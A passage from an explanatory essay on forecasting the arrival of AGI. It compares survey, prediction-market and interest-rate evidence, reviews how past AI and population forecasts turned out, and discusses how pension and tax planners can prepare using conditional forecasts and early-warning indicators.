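Definitions explain only part of the spread. The second Metaculus question requires a robot and the Forecasting Research Institute's leaves out physical work, yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier. Passing a few tests is easier than matching the best people in every profession. The forecasters also differ, since people who predict AI on a website in their spare time may be unusually impressed by it. Sarma and colleagues add that how a survey asks its question can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and that people at one organisation looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

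Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the expected date for AI doing "every task" became 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. Metaculus forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues think the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But these methods are less independent than they look, since the survey respondents and prediction-market traders had all just seen ChatGPT.

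Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already reflect any evidence pointing that way. When forecasters repeatedly move their dates for AGI earlier, the most likely explanation is that they have been reacting too slowly. The next revision could still move the dates later, particularly if investment in AI falls.

### How earlier forecasts have done

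Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's date until AGI arrives, but many forecasts of smaller steps can already be compared with results. In 2021 professional forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

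Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that progress on the numerical measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen in early 2028. A delay of a year would make little difference to someone planning a pension system.

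Recent benchmark forecasts were mostly too cautious, while the boldest forecasts of AI's real-world effects were too early. A benchmark score rises as soon as a model can do the problems, but replacing workers also requires the model to be reliable and workplaces to reorganise, which slows adoption. This record is a reason to expect AGI sooner than a cautious panel of forecasters does, but a weaker reason to expect its economic effects sooner.

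Few people have checked forecasts over several decades. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, collected predictions in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes. Expertise seems to help with some questions over 25 years and not others, and there are no past cases of AGI from which to learn whether it helps with forecasting AGI.

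Population forecasts have one of the better records. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion, despite the arrival of the contraceptive pill and far more productive crops. Part of this accuracy was probably luck, because errors about births and deaths can cancel out. Current projections are less settled than their smooth curves make them look. Even without AGI, the United Nations' estimate of the chance that the world's population will peak this century rose from about 30% to 80% in a decade.

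### What interest rates can tell us

Investors also forecast the future, and they lose money if they are wrong. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred investors' expectations from interest rates. They argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People lend money because they expect to value it later. If they think they will be much richer in thirty years, an extra $1,000 then will mean little to them, so they would sooner spend it now. If they think everyone will be dead, it will mean nothing. In both cases people want to save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge a higher rate. A standard formula for the real rate *r* is

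*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and there is no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the 3% rate to 8%.

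These rates apply if investors are sure of what is coming. Suppose investors in 2026 are pricing a bond that will pay $1,000, after inflation, in 2056. If growth stays at 2%, the bond is worth $407 today. If AGI raises growth to 30% in 2034, the bondholders will be so rich by 2056 that the bond is worth less than $1 today. If humanity dies out, it is worth nothing. When investors are unsure which of these will happen, the price is the average of the three values, weighted by their probabilities.

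| Chance of either the boom or extinction before 2056 | Price of the bond today | Real interest rate over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $366 | 3.4% |
| 30% | $285 | 4.2% |
| 50% | $204 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $41 | 10.6% |

If investors saw a 90% chance that AGI would soon transform the world, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But a 10% chance would raise rates by less than half a percentage point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident AGI will transform the world soon, though they may still consider it a serious possibility.

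When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have not indicated a boom since. CBO expects ten-year government bonds to yield 4.3% at the end of 2028, with inflation at 2.1%, which implies a real rate of about 2.2%. It expects rates to stay above their average for the past decade, but attributes this to larger federal debt and faster productivity growth. Even a clear rise in rates would therefore need careful interpretation.

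There are several objections to the idea that expecting AGI would raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AGI only gave everyone more food and furniture, extra money would soon lose its value. If it also offered an expensive cure for ageing, people might save as much as they could to afford it, and rates might not rise.

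It is also hard to profit from expecting extinction. Someone who borrows heavily gains only by spending the money beforehand, and must repay it with interest if extinction doesn't come. Most people who fear a catastrophe go on saving, perhaps because their savings matter only if it doesn't happen. Investors who expect a boom may prefer to buy shares in chipmakers, which would affect share prices more than bond prices.

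In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. People would then compete to build up wealth before AI arrived. He finds that even moderate versions of this would raise interest rates substantially in advance. If he is right, today's rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such a change.

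Chow and colleagues allowed that markets could be wrong. Investors in 2023 had no better data on AGI than anyone else, and few had ever made money by predicting a new growth regime.

### Planning for more than one future

A planner can often choose a policy without knowing the precise probability of a break. Suppose a government is choosing between two ways of funding pensions. Taxing only wages saves $10 billion compared with a broader tax if no break occurs, but loses $100 billion if machines replace most workers. On average, the broader tax is better whenever the chance of a break is above 10/110, or about 9%, so people who put that chance at 20% and 60% can both support it.

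Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This is sensible, but every detail that makes a scenario easier to imagine also makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. A ministry that prepared closely for one version of 2035 might therefore be no better prepared for the others.

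Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a stated event occurs, are more useful for comparing policies. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether their actions would change it. Harris and colleagues take a better approach, estimating budgets separately for a general rise in productivity, one that displaces workers, one that improves health, and a combination of all three. Officials can use these estimates to see that the same AI boom would need different pension rules if it made people live longer. But forecasters have to estimate the effects from economies without AGI, and they can't test a conditional forecast if the stated event never happens.

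The remaining option is to watch for early signs and change plans if they appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both signs may appear soon. If the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% success kept doubling every four months from METR's figure of 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the end of the year. If the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, 26% in August 2026, kept rising as fast as in the previous six months, it would pass half in early 2027.

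These calculations are themselves extrapolations, and Anthropic may define "leads" more loosely than Sarma and colleagues would. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously instead of relying on annual reviews.

A warning helps only if it comes early enough. If a legislature needs two years to change its tax system, it needs a sign that appears at least two years before wages start to fall. Unemployment figures would come too late, while measures of what AI can do might give enough notice but would produce more false alarms. The legislature could limit the harm from a false alarm by drafting the new tax law in advance and bringing it into force only if wages began to shrink as a share of national income.
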